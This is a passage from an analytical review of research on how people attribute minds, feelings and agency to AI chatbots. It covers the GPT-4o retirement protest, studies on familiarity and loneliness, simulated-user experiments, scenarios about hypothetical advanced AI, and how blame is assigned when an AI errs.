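Developers also influence what a model says about its own mind. Comșa quotes Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which was asked in March 2026 whether it was conscious. Its reply began "The short answer? No" and denied having feelings or a self. Many current systems answer similarly, and she thinks such answers very likely come from training rather than real self-assessment.

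This kind of training need not make a model worse at understanding people. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) compared three small models with versions of them in which safety training no longer had its usual effect. On a scale from 0 to 10, the altered versions rated their own consciousness about two points higher and their own agency nearly three points higher. But the original and altered versions did not differ significantly on three tests of working out what people know and believe. The largest gap was about four percentage points (p = 0.063), so a modest effect on one of the tests remains possible.

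Safety training also affected how the models rated animals. The safety-trained versions attributed less mind to animals than a comparison group of people did. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When the effect of safety training was removed, a model's rating of its own mind rose from 2.17 to 4.77 and its ratings of animals also rose, while its ratings of humans did not change significantly.

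A developer can therefore strengthen or weaken a model's claims to have a mind without much changing its measured social reasoning. However, Kim and colleagues tested models, not users, so their results don't show whether denials reduce how much mind people see. A flat "no" might reduce it by leaving out the expressed emotion that impressed many of Kang and colleagues' participants, but a long, thoughtful denial might increase it by reading as self-reflection. Comșa points out that it is somewhat paradoxical for a chatbot to use "I" to deny that it has a self, and she suggests that an answer could avoid the first person.

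### The protest over GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT's manner and capability at the same time. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*) when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which the company called its most advanced model, and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours people were protesting under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

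Many GPT-4o users described losing it as the loss of somebody they knew. Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August and found that about 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, while 13% were about depending on it for work. Someone who had named their chatbot Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another user told OpenAI, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) examined 150 posts from the first two days and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones.

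OpenAI partly accepted the complaint about style, saying that feedback about GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It gave these improvements as one reason for retiring GPT-4o. When it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, users revolted again, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributed partly to the newer model's colder personality.

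Better models usually have better manners too, but in this episode some users thought the manners had got worse. Some people clearly felt that the upgrade had lost its "soul", which we would not expect if people simply attributed more mind to more capable systems.

But the protest is weak evidence of how users in general felt. People who preferred GPT-5, or hadn't noticed the change, had no reason to post under a hashtag for saving GPT-4o. Lai's 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate their grief. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day by the time of its final retirement. That is hard to reconcile with most users feeling they had lost a friend. The figure may understate the model's appeal, though, since not everybody had the option, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is still a great many people.

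The posts also mix several grievances. Some users complained about capability, saying that GPT-5 was less creative and less reliable. Others objected to losing the choice. About half of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" also demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about lost choice. Users had also been talking to GPT-4o for months and had no history with GPT-5, so almost any replacement might have felt unfamiliar.

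In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested whether the newer models really were less empathetic. They ran GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini through 14 scripted conversations about problems such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness, five times each. Average empathy scores were 8.73, 8.80 and 8.83 out of 10, and did not differ significantly. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis but more inclined to give advice that a professional should give.

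This does not show that the users imagined the change. An AI judge on the researchers' own commercial platform gave the scores, and the full GPT-5 wasn't among the models tested. The researchers also instructed every model to "be warm", which could have removed the difference users complained about. Empathy may also be the wrong quality to measure. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, expressing its own feelings made a chatbot seem much more conscious, but recognising someone else's had little effect.

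### Is believability separate from capability?

In *Perceived AGI*, Cochinescu (2026) sums up the view that style matters more than ability as "believability is not capability", where believability is how far a user attributes an inner life to a system. He writes that a chatbot could "win every benchmark and still feel like a vending machine", while a much weaker one could feel like somebody.

One proposal is that four qualities make a chatbot believable. "Time" is a sense that it goes on existing between conversations, and "truth" is a willingness to admit doubt and mistakes. "Entropy" is variety that still fits a recognisable character, and "love" is a bias towards one particular user. Each must be a quality that the same underlying model can show more or less of. Users would notice these qualities from both what the chatbot writes and when it writes, for example if it sends a message without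 being asked or adds an afterthought a moment later.

So far these are predictions, and Cochinescu reports no data from users. He also has a commercial interest in the answer, because he operates a companion app that already sends double replies and unprompted messages. He cites an earlier study that counts against his predictions, in which characters in a virtual world did not seem more believable when they acted on their own initiative. He expects private conversations to be different, and proposes comparing a chatbot that sometimes writes first with an otherwise identical one that only replies, while measuring how well both do their tasks.

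A system can become more believable without becoming more capable. A healthcare robot, for example, received higher ratings when its screen showed a face, although it worked no better. But the evidence suggests that capability also contributes, since GPT-3 scored far higher than ELIZA.

The disagreement also depends on what counts as a mind. An "inner life" is close to experience, and ratings of experience have hardly changed with capability. Capability has had a clearer effect on ratings of agency, so someone could accept the slogan about feelings but reject it about thinking.

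### Better models can also produce better cues

People who think capability matters can also reply that style takes ability. A weak model can say "I feel sad", but it will struggle to stay in character for an hour, remember why it was sad, or admit a mistake at the right moment. This may partly explain why GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 with the same prompts in the 2023 Turing test. Kang and colleagues similarly argue that developers who improve a model's self-reflection (its ability to monitor its own reasoning) to make it perform better may also make it seem more conscious.

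Greater capability could then lead people to attribute more mind to a system by improving the cues, even if it had no effect when the cues stayed the same. The invented ratings below, on a scale from 1 to 7, illustrate this.

| | Plain manner | Expressive manner |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Stronger model | 2.0 | 4.0 |

A researcher who tested only plain chatbots would find that capability makes no difference to how much mind people see in them, while one who tested only expressive chatbots would find that it adds a point, because the stronger model is more convincing. Most comparisons of real products set an old, plain one against a new, expressive one. A researcher who did this would find a rise of two points but couldn't tell how much of it came from capability.

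An experiment could test all four combinations of capability and persona by giving a weak and a strong model the same two personas and measuring their success on tasks. It would need human participants, because simulated users respond much less to an AI's characteristics than people do. The results would not predict how much mind people will see in commercial systems, because companies decide how to use the extra ability. People may see more mind in each new release if companies train stronger models to be warmer and more forthcoming about themselves, but ratings could stay flat or fall if companies train them to be businesslike, even as the models become more able to seem like they have minds.

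## How much depends on the user and on familiarity?

Two people can use the same release of a chatbot and disagree completely about whether it has a mind. In the AIMS surveys, the spread of scores on the 100-point mind perception index implies that two randomly chosen Americans would typically differ by about 25 points. Average ratings of the 14 AI systems that Ladak and colleagues asked about differed less, spanning less than 18 points for agency and about 12 for experience.

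This comparison is rough because the two surveys used different questions, AIMS respondents may each have had a different system in mind, and some people give high numbers to everything. Some systems, such as GPT-3 and ELIZA, also differ by much more than these 14 did. But among systems that work reasonably well, the person giving the rating seems to matter at least as much as the system.

### A first look at a chatbot

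People may differ partly because some have seen more of chatbots than others. *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2026) reports four experiments with language models including ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's LLaMA. Some participants read short examples of a chatbot's replies, and others talked to one. According to one of the researchers' summary for general readers, *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (QOSHE, 2026), even brief exposure led people to attribute more agency to the chatbot and, in some cases, more experience. The summary gives the direction of these changes but not their size, and it doesn't compare the models, so it doesn't show whether brief exposure matters more than which system people see.

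Reading selected examples sometimes raised attribution of mind more than a live conversation did. According to QOSHE, this is because many people who talked to the chatbot asked it plain factual questions, as they would a search engine, while the examples also showed humour, creativity and unusual reasoning.

If that is right, a system's capability can affect people's ratings only to the extent that they see it. Someone who asks a very capable model for train times sees little that a much weaker one couldn't do. But humour is also a social cue, so the examples may have worked by making the chatbot seem more like a person rather than by showing what it could do.

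A rise after first exposure also differs from a rise with capability. A newcomer who discovers that chatbots can write a decent poem may attribute more mind to them, but not raise that estimate again when a later model writes a better poem.

Exposure to AI may even change what people mean by a mind. Jacobs's doctoral thesis, *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, reports that after people had seen language models at work, they rated their own agency and experience higher and thought of these capacities as less uniquely human. Ratings from before and after a first encounter may therefore not be on quite the same scale.

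### Lonely people, and people who want company

If the wish for social contact leads people to anthropomorphise, lonely people should see more mind in chatbots. Jacobs found that lonelier people attributed more experience to language models, to a degree that depended on their prior exposure, but loneliness did not predict how much agency people attributed. This would make sense if lonely people are looking for something that can care about them, which takes more than the ability to plan.

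Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found no such link. They randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The analysis covers the 155 people who finished, 78 of whom had used Replika. On days 7, 14 and 21, participants rated Replika or the games on 22 items about experience, agency, consciousness and human likeness.

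People who agreed more strongly on day 1 that they wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now" anthropomorphised Replika more over the three weeks (a correlation of 0.40). With only 78 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6. Some participants also attributed human qualities to the word games, but those who wanted company were no more likely to do so. Loneliness on the first day had almost no relationship to how much people anthropomorphised Replika (0.03).

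Guingrich and Graziano suggest that loneliness differs from the desire to connect, because people who have been lonely for years may distrust others and stop looking for contact. Another possible explanation for the conflict with Jacobs's thesis is that only six of the 22 items were about feelings, so a link between loneliness and experience alone would have been diluted in the total score.

Guingrich and Graziano also tested how well 29 characteristics measured on day 1 predicted a person's later ratings of Replika. A conservative statistical model that kept only six of them explained about 35% of the variation. A second model with 20 predictors explained 75%, but much of that probably comes from fitting chance patterns in the data, because the model had so many predictors for so few people.

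Even 35% is a lot, since everyone in the analysis used the same app. But five of the six characteristics were beliefs about AI or attitudes towards it. People who already believed AI systems have agency tended to attribute more mind to Replika, which isn't surprising and doesn't explain where the belief came from.

### Whether the impression lasts

If people see a mind in a chatbot partly because it is new to them, the impression should weaken with use. The Replika trial mostly didn't test this. Guingrich and Graziano report no test of whether ratings of Replika rose or fell between day 7 and day 21. They also couldn't collect a rating on day 1, before participants had met the chatbot, so the trial would have missed any jump in the first week. The correlation between ratings and the desire for company was 0.34, 0.45 and 0.38 at the three surveys. This shows that largely the same people kept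 giving the higher ratings, but everyone's ratings could have risen or fallen together without changing the correlation.

Participants' interest in Replika seems to have worn off. In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of respondents said they had continued to use it after the trial ended, compared with 62% for the word games. But people can lose interest in something without changing their view of its mind.

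Earlier studies that Guingrich and Graziano review had mixed results. Croes and Antheunis (2021) had 118 people talk to Mitsuku, an older chatbot, seven times over three weeks. People came to like it less and tell it less about themselves, and at the end they did not see it as a friend. Skjuve and colleagues (2022) followed new Replika users for 12 weeks and found that their relationships with it gradually deepened. In a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues (2025), people who used ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Pi for emotional conversations became more attached to the chatbots.

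These studies don't establish that novelty wears off with weak chatbots but not with strong ones. If it did, capability would affect how long the impression lasts more than how strong it is at first. Croes and Antheunis told people to get acquainted with Mitsuku, while Skjuve and colleagues followed people who were already using Replika, so people who tired of it quickly had presumably left before the study began. Liking, closeness and attachment are also different from attributing a mind.

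Heyselaar's explanation for the failed politeness experiment is that people stop treating a technology socially once it is familiar. This refers to familiarity that builds across a society over decades, not in one user over weeks. Both kinds could matter for chatbots. For example, a teenager who first tries one in 2026 is new to that product but has grown up hearing about chatbots.

Chatbots with memory complicate the question further because they change as people use them. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) point out in *The User-In-Context Framework* that a user's 500th conversation is with a meaningfully different chatbot from their 10th, partly because of what the user has told it. A user who confides in a chatbot may get more intimate replies, which encourage more confiding. If this user then attributes a lot of mind to the chatbot, a researcher can't easily tell how much of that comes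 from the user and how much from the system.

Such adaptation could strengthen the bond even if the model becomes no more capable. *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* reports that people felt closer to a language model whose personality resembled their own, although they knew it was artificial. Its three experiments, with 100 participants each, compared models that imitated different personalities, such as an extrovert and an introvert. They measured how connected people felt, not how much mind they attributed to the model, but the results suggest that no single personality suits every user.

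### Do people who know more see less mind?

Surveys disagree about the effect of familiarity, but three link it to attributing more mind to AI. Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to attribute consciousness to it, according to the University of Waterloo. Jacobs and his colleagues found that people with more prior exposure to chatbots attributed more mind to them. In the study by Kang and colleagues, people who knew more about language models and used them more often gave higher ratings of consciousness.

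Mara and colleagues (2026), by contrast, found that people who knew more about AI anthropomorphised it less. Their study, summarised in Human-IST's *Paper accepted at the CHI Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems* (2026), had laypeople and AI experts judge a language model from excerpts of realistic conversations, and the pattern held in both groups. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the same paper, gives average anthropomorphism scores of 3.14 for 307 members of the public and 2.72 for 130 experts. It adds that loneliness and other personal traits did not predict the scores.

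Separating use from knowledge resolves part of the conflict. Someone can talk to a chatbot for two hours every evening without learning anything about how it works. "Knowledge" can also mean knowing what chatbots can do or knowing how they work, and the two may have opposite effects. A more basic problem is that people choose how much to use chatbots and how much to learn about them, which even perfect measures of use and knowledge would not solve.

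Suppose that neither using chatbots nor knowing how they work changes how much mind people attribute to them. In this invented example, 50 of 100 people are inclined to see minds in machines and always rate a chatbot's mind at 4 out of 7, while the 50 sceptics always rate it at 2. The inclined people enjoy chatbots more, so more of them become frequent users. The sceptics like to find out how things work, so more of them study the models.

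| Group | Inclined (rate 4) | Sceptics (rate 2) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent users | 40 | 20 | 3.3 |
| Everyone else | 10 | 30 | 2.5 |
| Studied how the models work | 10 | 20 | 2.7 |
| Everyone else | 40 | 30 | 3.1 |

A survey of these 100 people would find that frequent users attribute more mind to AI and knowledgeable people attribute less, even though nobody's rating ever changed. The same method could produce the opposite result if different people chose to learn how chatbots work. For example, if people studied chatbots because they had begun to wonder whether one was conscious, greater knowledge would go with higher ratings, as Kang and colleagues found.

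According to Human-IST, laypeople who anthropomorphised the model more also had a stronger intention to use it. This is some evidence that seeing a mind in a model leads people to use it, and not only that using it leads them to see a mind. Among experts, anthropomorphism went with discomfort. Experts who feel uneasy about seeing a mind in a chatbot may also be reluctant to admit it, which would make knowledge seem to lower attribution more than it does.

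Age differences also don't fit the idea that people simply see more mind in AI the more they use it. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested 1,530 American adults with a simulated language model that answered in text or in text and speech, and called itself either "I" or "the system". Gen Z participants, aged 18 to 26, anthropomorphised it less than older generations did. If familiarity with digital technology generally made people see more mind in it, one would expect the youngest adults to give the highest ratings.

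Experiments avoid self-selection because the researcher decides who sees what. The exposure experiments suggest that a little contact with a chatbot raises attribution of mind, so self-selection probably doesn't explain the whole link between use and attribution. The closest experimental evidence on knowledge is the machine video that Chen and colleagues showed. It did not lower ratings, but a few minutes of explanation teaches people much less about AI than a career in the field.

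### Simulated users

Yan and colleagues used language models in place of human users in all 23,400 of their conversations. This let them assign users to be anxious or outgoing, which researchers can't do with people for the length of an experiment.

The model playing the user received a short description of an ordinary person, either alone or with a few sentences about one of 13 characteristics. One characteristic was anxious attachment, described as fearing abandonment and needing closeness to feel secure. The table shows the average change in the share of the user's messages that treated the assistant as having a mind. It covers the six user characteristics with the largest effects and every change to the assistant.

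| What the researchers changed | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| User is anxious about attachment | +13.4 |
| User is extraverted | +12.1 |
| User lacks meaningful connection | +10.2 |
| User is curious and imaginative | +8.5 |
| User has a strong need to understand and predict | +7.6 |
| User is prone to worry | +5.2 |
| Assistant has facts about the user from "earlier sessions" | +3.2 |
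| Assistant is sycophantic (puts the user's comfort first) | +1.0 |
| Assistant encourages the user's independence | 0.0 |

Taken at face value, these results mean that the user matters far more than the assistant's manner. When instructed to be sycophantic, assistants presented themselves as having a mind in a larger share of their messages (15.2 percentage points more), but the simulated users hardly reacted.

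That is a reason to doubt the simulation, because a chatbot's talk about itself and its feelings did sway many of the real people in Kang and colleagues' study. Yan and colleagues warn that their method may also exaggerate how much the user matters. A model given a description of someone desperate for closeness will tend to play that part in every message, whereas a real person with an anxious attachment style may just want help with a spreadsheet.

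The results also depended heavily on which model played the user. The description of anxious attachment raised the share by 24 points when Claude Haiku 5.5 played the user and by 1.6 points when GPT-6.1 Sol did. None of the 13 characteristics had a statistically significant effect with all four models that played users. Describing the user as having little experience of AI raised the share, but so did describing the user as having a lot. This looks more like a sign that mentioning AI in the description affects how the model plays the user than a finding about experience.

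The measure is also fairly broad, since asking "What do you think?" is enough to count, and outgoing people presumably ask that more often. When the researchers excluded such requests, the effects of anxious attachment and extraversion fell by about half but remained significant.

Some of the pattern agrees with research on people. The simulated users who lacked connection resemble the participants who wanted company and saw more of a mind in Replika. Guingrich and Graziano also cite an experiment by Bartz and colleagues (2016) in which attachment anxiety predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did. I think anxious attachment is a good candidate for a study with human users, but I wouldn't rely on the figure of 13.4.

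With three of the four models that played users, messages that treated the assistant as having a mind were most common in the second exchange, then became rarer. The researchers read 40 longer conversations in which such a message appeared in the second exchange, and found that this behavior faded in 32 of them, often because the user had turned to the task. This fits the idea that a few early cues produce most of the effect. But a user who turns to a task hasn't necessarily changed their mind about the chatbot. The conversations also lasted ten exchanges at most, so they can't show what happens over months.

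Zaman and Hale plan to study how a chatbot's design and repeated use affect users' beliefs about it. Their proposal appears in *ToM4AI 2026*, a collection of workshop papers (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026).

### What an average can hide

Differences between users can change the shape of the curve researchers see. In a hypothetical example, everyone rates a chatbot 1 until it impresses them and 4 from then on, but some people are easier to impress than others.

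| | Weak system | Middling system | Strong system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily impressed user | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Moderately sceptical user | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Very sceptical user | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Average | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The average rating rises steadily, as it would if attribution scaled with capability, but each user's rating jumps at most once and then stays flat. A researcher who extended the trend would predict an average of 5 for an even stronger system, but all three users would still rate it 4.

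An average can also stay flat while individuals change a great deal. Half the users might go from 2 to 4 as they see more of what chatbots can do, while the other half go from 4 to 2 as they learn how the models work, leaving the average at 3. The nearly flat AIMS results could hide changes like these. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people about several systems, or about each new system as it appears, and publish individual changes as well as averages.

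## Would far more capable or more autonomous systems be granted more mind?

Almost all the machines in these studies already existed when people rated them. If people attribute more mind only to machines that match humans at nearly everything, comparing current chatbots would not reveal it. Some researchers have therefore described fictional systems far more advanced than any people know and asked participants how much mind those systems would have.

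### A colleague called Emma

Ladak and Caviola (2025) ran five experiments for *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, in which a total of 3,455 participants imagined AI systems indistinguishable from humans in behaviour, appearance and functioning. On average, participants thought even the most advanced systems were about as conscious as an ant, and far less conscious than a chimpanzee or a human.

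In an experiment Caviola described on PRISM, more than 1,000 Americans imagined working for a company in 2100 and meeting a new colleague, Emma, in an hour-long video call. Emma is warm, a little shy at first, and talks about her life and dreams. Participants learn only afterwards that she is an AI designed to pass for human. They then rated, from 0 to 100, to what extent Emma, ChatGPT, an ant, a chimpanzee and a human have real feelings.

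Each participant read one of six versions of the story. The second to fifth versions each kept what came before and added something.

| What participants read about Emma | Average rating of her feelings |
|---|---|
| She looks and behaves like a human in one video call | Slightly above ChatGPT, far below an ant |
| All experts also agree that she has real feelings | Between ChatGPT and an ant |
| The participant also sees her daily for a year and forms a strong bond | Still below an ant |
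| She is also an exact digital copy of a human brain | Slightly below an ant |
| She also has a robotic body that looks and moves like a human one | Level with an ant |
| She is a childhood friend whose brain surgeons gradually replaced with chips | Above an ant, but closer to an ant than to a chimpanzee |

In the first version, Emma can already do whatever a human colleague can do in a video call, but this greater capability raised her rating only slightly above ChatGPT's. The later additions of expert agreement, a bond and a copied brain together raised it more, although none of them makes her better at her job.

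Social cues also had surprisingly little effect. Emma has a face, a voice, a name and a friendly manner, and she talks about herself. The story may weaken these cues because someone who knows that engineers built Emma to be indistinguishable from a human can explain why she acts shy without supposing that she feels shy.

Gradually replacing a human brain had the largest effect, but in that version Emma also had a biological body, a long friendship with the participant and a human past. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) reports an earlier version of the study in which Emma had a biological body and a chip containing an exact replica of a human brain. Her average rating stayed at roughly the level of an ant, so the friendship or the human past probably mattered more than the biological body.

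Rating Emma level with an ant may also be less dismissive than it sounds. On PRISM, Caviola put ChatGPT at about 10 and the ant at "maybe 45". If those figures are roughly right, Emma's rating is well above the bottom of the scale.

### Two groups behind one average

Ladak and Caviola found that many people gave the more advanced systems very low ratings, while others gave them very high ones.

Suppose 50 of 100 people rate Emma's feelings at 5, meaning almost none, and the other 50 rate them at 85, nearly as high as a person's. The average is 45, close to the ant's, but nobody in the group thinks Emma feels about as much as an ant. If ten of the people who chose 5 switched to 85, the average would rise to 53, and a researcher who looked only at averages might conclude that everyone had raised their rating slightly.

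Some sceptics reject machine feelings on principle. In the earlier version of the study, 44% of participants said AI could never have feelings, 31% were unsure and 25% thought it possible. Many mentioned the lack of biology as a reason. Caviola describes a separate study in which people attributed about half as much sentience to a "digital human" as to a biological one, even though the researchers had told them that both could suffer and feel pleasure to the same extent.

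If someone believes that only living things can feel, a more capable machine gives them no new reason to think it feels. But it might persuade people who are unsure. Progress in AI could then both raise the average amount of mind people attribute to AI and widen the disagreement. Ladak and Caviola warn that public views could diverge sharply.

Some of the extra disagreement about advanced systems may come from the scale, though. Ratings can't differ much when nearly everyone rates ChatGPT close to 0, but they can spread out when some people rate a more advanced system higher.

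### An assistant called Corion

Emma's story combines human-like behaviour, emotional expression and independence. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) separated autonomy from sentience. In four experiments, 2,702 American adults read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and searches for and summarises information.

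The first experiment varied Corion's autonomy. Some participants read that Corion can turn itself on at any time and acts completely independently. In this version, when a cool breeze lowered the room's temperature, Corion switched itself on, gave up its goal of doing maths and read about wind and heat. Others read that Corion can never turn itself on, and that it stayed off until someone needed a calculation.

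The second experiment varied sentience. In one version, Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and remained content long afterwards, while in the other it had no sensations, moods or emotions. In both experiments, participants rated Corion from 0 to 100 on six mental capacities, such as thinking analytically and having feelings.

Information about autonomy raised the average mind rating by about 28 points, and information about sentience raised it by about 45. The effect size, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much ratings vary within the groups. The standard deviation was about 19 points for autonomy and 21 for sentience, giving effect sizes of d = 1.47 and d = 2.14.

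If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen reader of the autonomous description would give Corion a higher mind rating than a randomly chosen reader of the other description about 85% of the time, and a higher sentience rating about 93% of the time. Both effects are well above a d of 0.8, which psychologists usually call large.

The comparisons were extreme, so making an existing assistant somewhat more autonomous could have a far smaller effect. The Corion without autonomy is less independent than a thermostat, which turns the heating on by itself, and no ordinary product upgrade would turn such a machine into one that picks its own goals.

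The researchers also told participants what Corion could do. Someone who has just read that it has moods and emotions may simply repeat that description when rating its capacity for feelings. In real use, people have to infer from a system's behaviour whether it has goals or feelings, and they may not conclude what the participants were told.

Autonomy is also different from capability. Corion did the same kinds of work in both descriptions, but people attributed more mind to the autonomous version. They did so even though it abandoned its calculations to read about the weather, which would make it a worse assistant for anyone waiting for an answer. People similarly attributed more mind to unpredictable gadgets and a robot that cheated.

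### Autonomy and sentience together

The third and fourth experiments combined the descriptions, so that Corion had both qualities, neither, or only one. The fourth, with 1,451 participants, also removed the labels "autonomy" and "sentience", in case the words themselves had influenced people.

The table shows how strongly each description affected each rating in the fourth experiment. The numbers are partial eta squared, the share of the variation in a rating that one description explains after setting aside the effects of the other.

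| Rating | Autonomy description | Sentience description |
|---|---|---|
| Corion's autonomy | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Corion's sentience | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Corion's mind | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Harm from AI in general | 0.003 | No significant effect |

In both experiments, mind ratings were highest for the Corion with both qualities and lowest for the one with neither. Sentience again had a much larger effect than autonomy. This may be partly because the mind scale emphasizes feelings, since its scores correlated very strongly with ratings of sentience in all four experiments (0.84 to 0.89).

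Each description mainly changed the rating that matched it. But in the first experiment, information about autonomy had considerably raised ratings of Corion's sentience (d = 1.30), although the description didn't mention feelings. People seem to infer feelings from autonomy when they aren't told whether a system has feelings, and to do so much less when they are told.

Even the first experiment's result may not be mostly about feelings, because the sentience questions covered perceiving with the senses as well as feeling pain. An assistant that switches itself on when the room cools must detect the temperature, so readers could reasonably give it a higher sentience score without thinking that it feels anything.

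Autonomy also made people see AI in general as slightly more harmful in every experiment that varied it. Sentience had this effect in the second experiment but not in the two that described autonomy separately. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people who read only that Corion could feel assumed it was autonomous too, and that this autonomy worried them. Neither quality had a consistent effect on support for banning advanced forms of AI.

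### More agency, little experience

The two sets of results seem to conflict. Participants who read that Corion was sentient rated its sentience at 69 out of 100 in the second experiment, but the version of Emma that every expert considered conscious scored lower than an ant.

The difference probably arises because the story presented Corion's feelings as fact, while participants had to judge Emma's from her behaviour and from what experts believed. They also rated Emma alongside an ant, a chimpanzee and a human. People rated Corion on its own, and might have given it much less than 69 if they had also had to rate a chimpanzee.

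Both studies are consistent with people attributing more agency, but still little experience, to more autonomous systems. Participants accepted that Corion could set its own goals without feeling anything. Ladak and Caviola asked only about feelings, so their results don't show how much agency people saw in Emma. The same person might rate her far above an ant in ability to plan and below it in capacity for pain. Existing systems show a milder version of this split. In one survey, people rated Cicero and AgentGPT higher than ChatGPT on agency but rated every AI low on experience.

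Pauketat and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who saw an AI as more autonomous thought it more competent but less warm and less capable of pain and pleasure. Autonomy may therefore push the two dimensions in opposite directions in some settings. Still, users could infer that a very autonomous agent has feelings even if the company releasing it says nothing about them, as the first Corion experiment suggests.

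### Unease at machines that feel

People may resist attributing feelings to machines because they find the idea disturbing. In *Feeling robots and human zombies* (2012), Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner investigated why very human-like robots unnerve people, a reaction known as the uncanny valley. People found a robot more unnerving, and attributed more experience to it, when they saw its human-like face than when they saw the wiring at the back of its head.

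A face might be disturbing for other reasons, so Gray and Wegner also described a computer with no human-like appearance. People were more uneasy when the computer could feel than when it could plan and control itself or was merely powerful. A man who could not feel also unsettled them. Gray and Wegner concluded that people regard feeling as essential to humans and foreign to machines, and that a feeling machine disturbs them because it breaks this expectation.

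Discomfort could help explain Emma's low ratings if people relieve it by deciding that she can't feel. But Gray and Wegner showed that seeing feelings in a machine causes unease, not that unease causes people to deny the feelings. A person can be disturbed by a machine because they believe it is suffering.

Discomfort can also have sources other than feelings. Pauketat and colleagues describe a study by Stein and colleagues in which people found a complex AI eerie whether or not it had a human-like body, but found a simple algorithm eerie only if it had one. In the Corion experiments, autonomy was the more reliable source of perceived threat, although fearing harm is different from finding something eerie.

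Caviola suggests that people may also have practical motives for doubting that AI systems can feel. If the systems could feel, they might need legal protection, which could make services more expensive and restrict how people use them. He compares this to how some people deny that animals have minds partly because they want to eat them. These motives could influence people without their noticing, so asking people for their reasons may not reveal the influence.

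### People who build their own agents

Some users already have agents that act without a prompt. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built or modified AI companions by adding features such as long-term memory, scheduled wake-ups and tools to general-purpose language models. Nine described their agents as romantic partners.

One woman briefly mentioned to her agent that she regretted not attending a particular school. Later, after a timer activated the agent, it searched the school's website without being asked. She was moved that it had remembered. She knew the timer was part of a program, but said "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment".

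Feng and colleagues also inspected the code and documentation of twelve open-source projects and found the same division of labour. In a companion called pulse, for example, a timer wakes the language model while the user is away, and the model can explore, create something, contact the user or rest. Feng and colleagues argue that users perceive autonomy where the code leaves a choice to the model. Knowing how the timer works doesn't remove that impression, because the timer doesn't determine what the model will do.

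The school search also shows that a better system can provide a better cue, since ELIZA could bring up an earlier remark but couldn't look up a school.

Developers still influence what users notice. Work assistants in the same set of projects also run while the user is away, but they mostly tidy their records or follow up on tasks. Companions more often write notes about their own day. Users might therefore see more mind in a companion than in an equally autonomous assistant, but Feng and colleagues can't show this because they interviewed only companion users.

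It is hard to say how these women would have answered questions on a rating scale. One said she knew that AI has no consciousness, but that her agent, when it could express itself more, felt like "a being with a soul and consciousness". *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) found the same tension among people attached to AI. In about 40% of the cases it analysed, users spoke of the AI as having an independent consciousness, and in about 27% they acknowledged that it was a data-driven program. The paper compares this to suspending disbelief to enjoy a story.

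These users had sought out close relationships with AI, so their responses can't show how people in general respond to agents. For example, an accountant whose agent files invoices overnight may never wonder what the agent wanted to do.

### Whom people blame when an AI errs

Blame also shows how people think about these systems, because people are usually blamed for what they could have foreseen or prevented. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, mock jurors each considered two of four accidental harms involving generative AI, such as a loss of data or a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. They divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself, and 36 per cent of them assigned some fault to the AI.

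The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it, some or all of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim instead of the company.

People also blame faulty brakes for a crash, so blaming an AI doesn't necessarily mean seeing a mind in it. Nguyen and colleagues had taught participants to look for a lack of care and for foreseeable harm, which suggests that some who blamed the AI meant more than that it had malfunctioned. But participants may have applied those legal tests loosely to a machine.

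Adding another human to the story may do little to reduce the role people assign to the AI. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated the user's role lower when the story included a developer, but their ratings of the AI's role stayed much the same. They still held the developer responsible even when they thought the AI had played a leading part.

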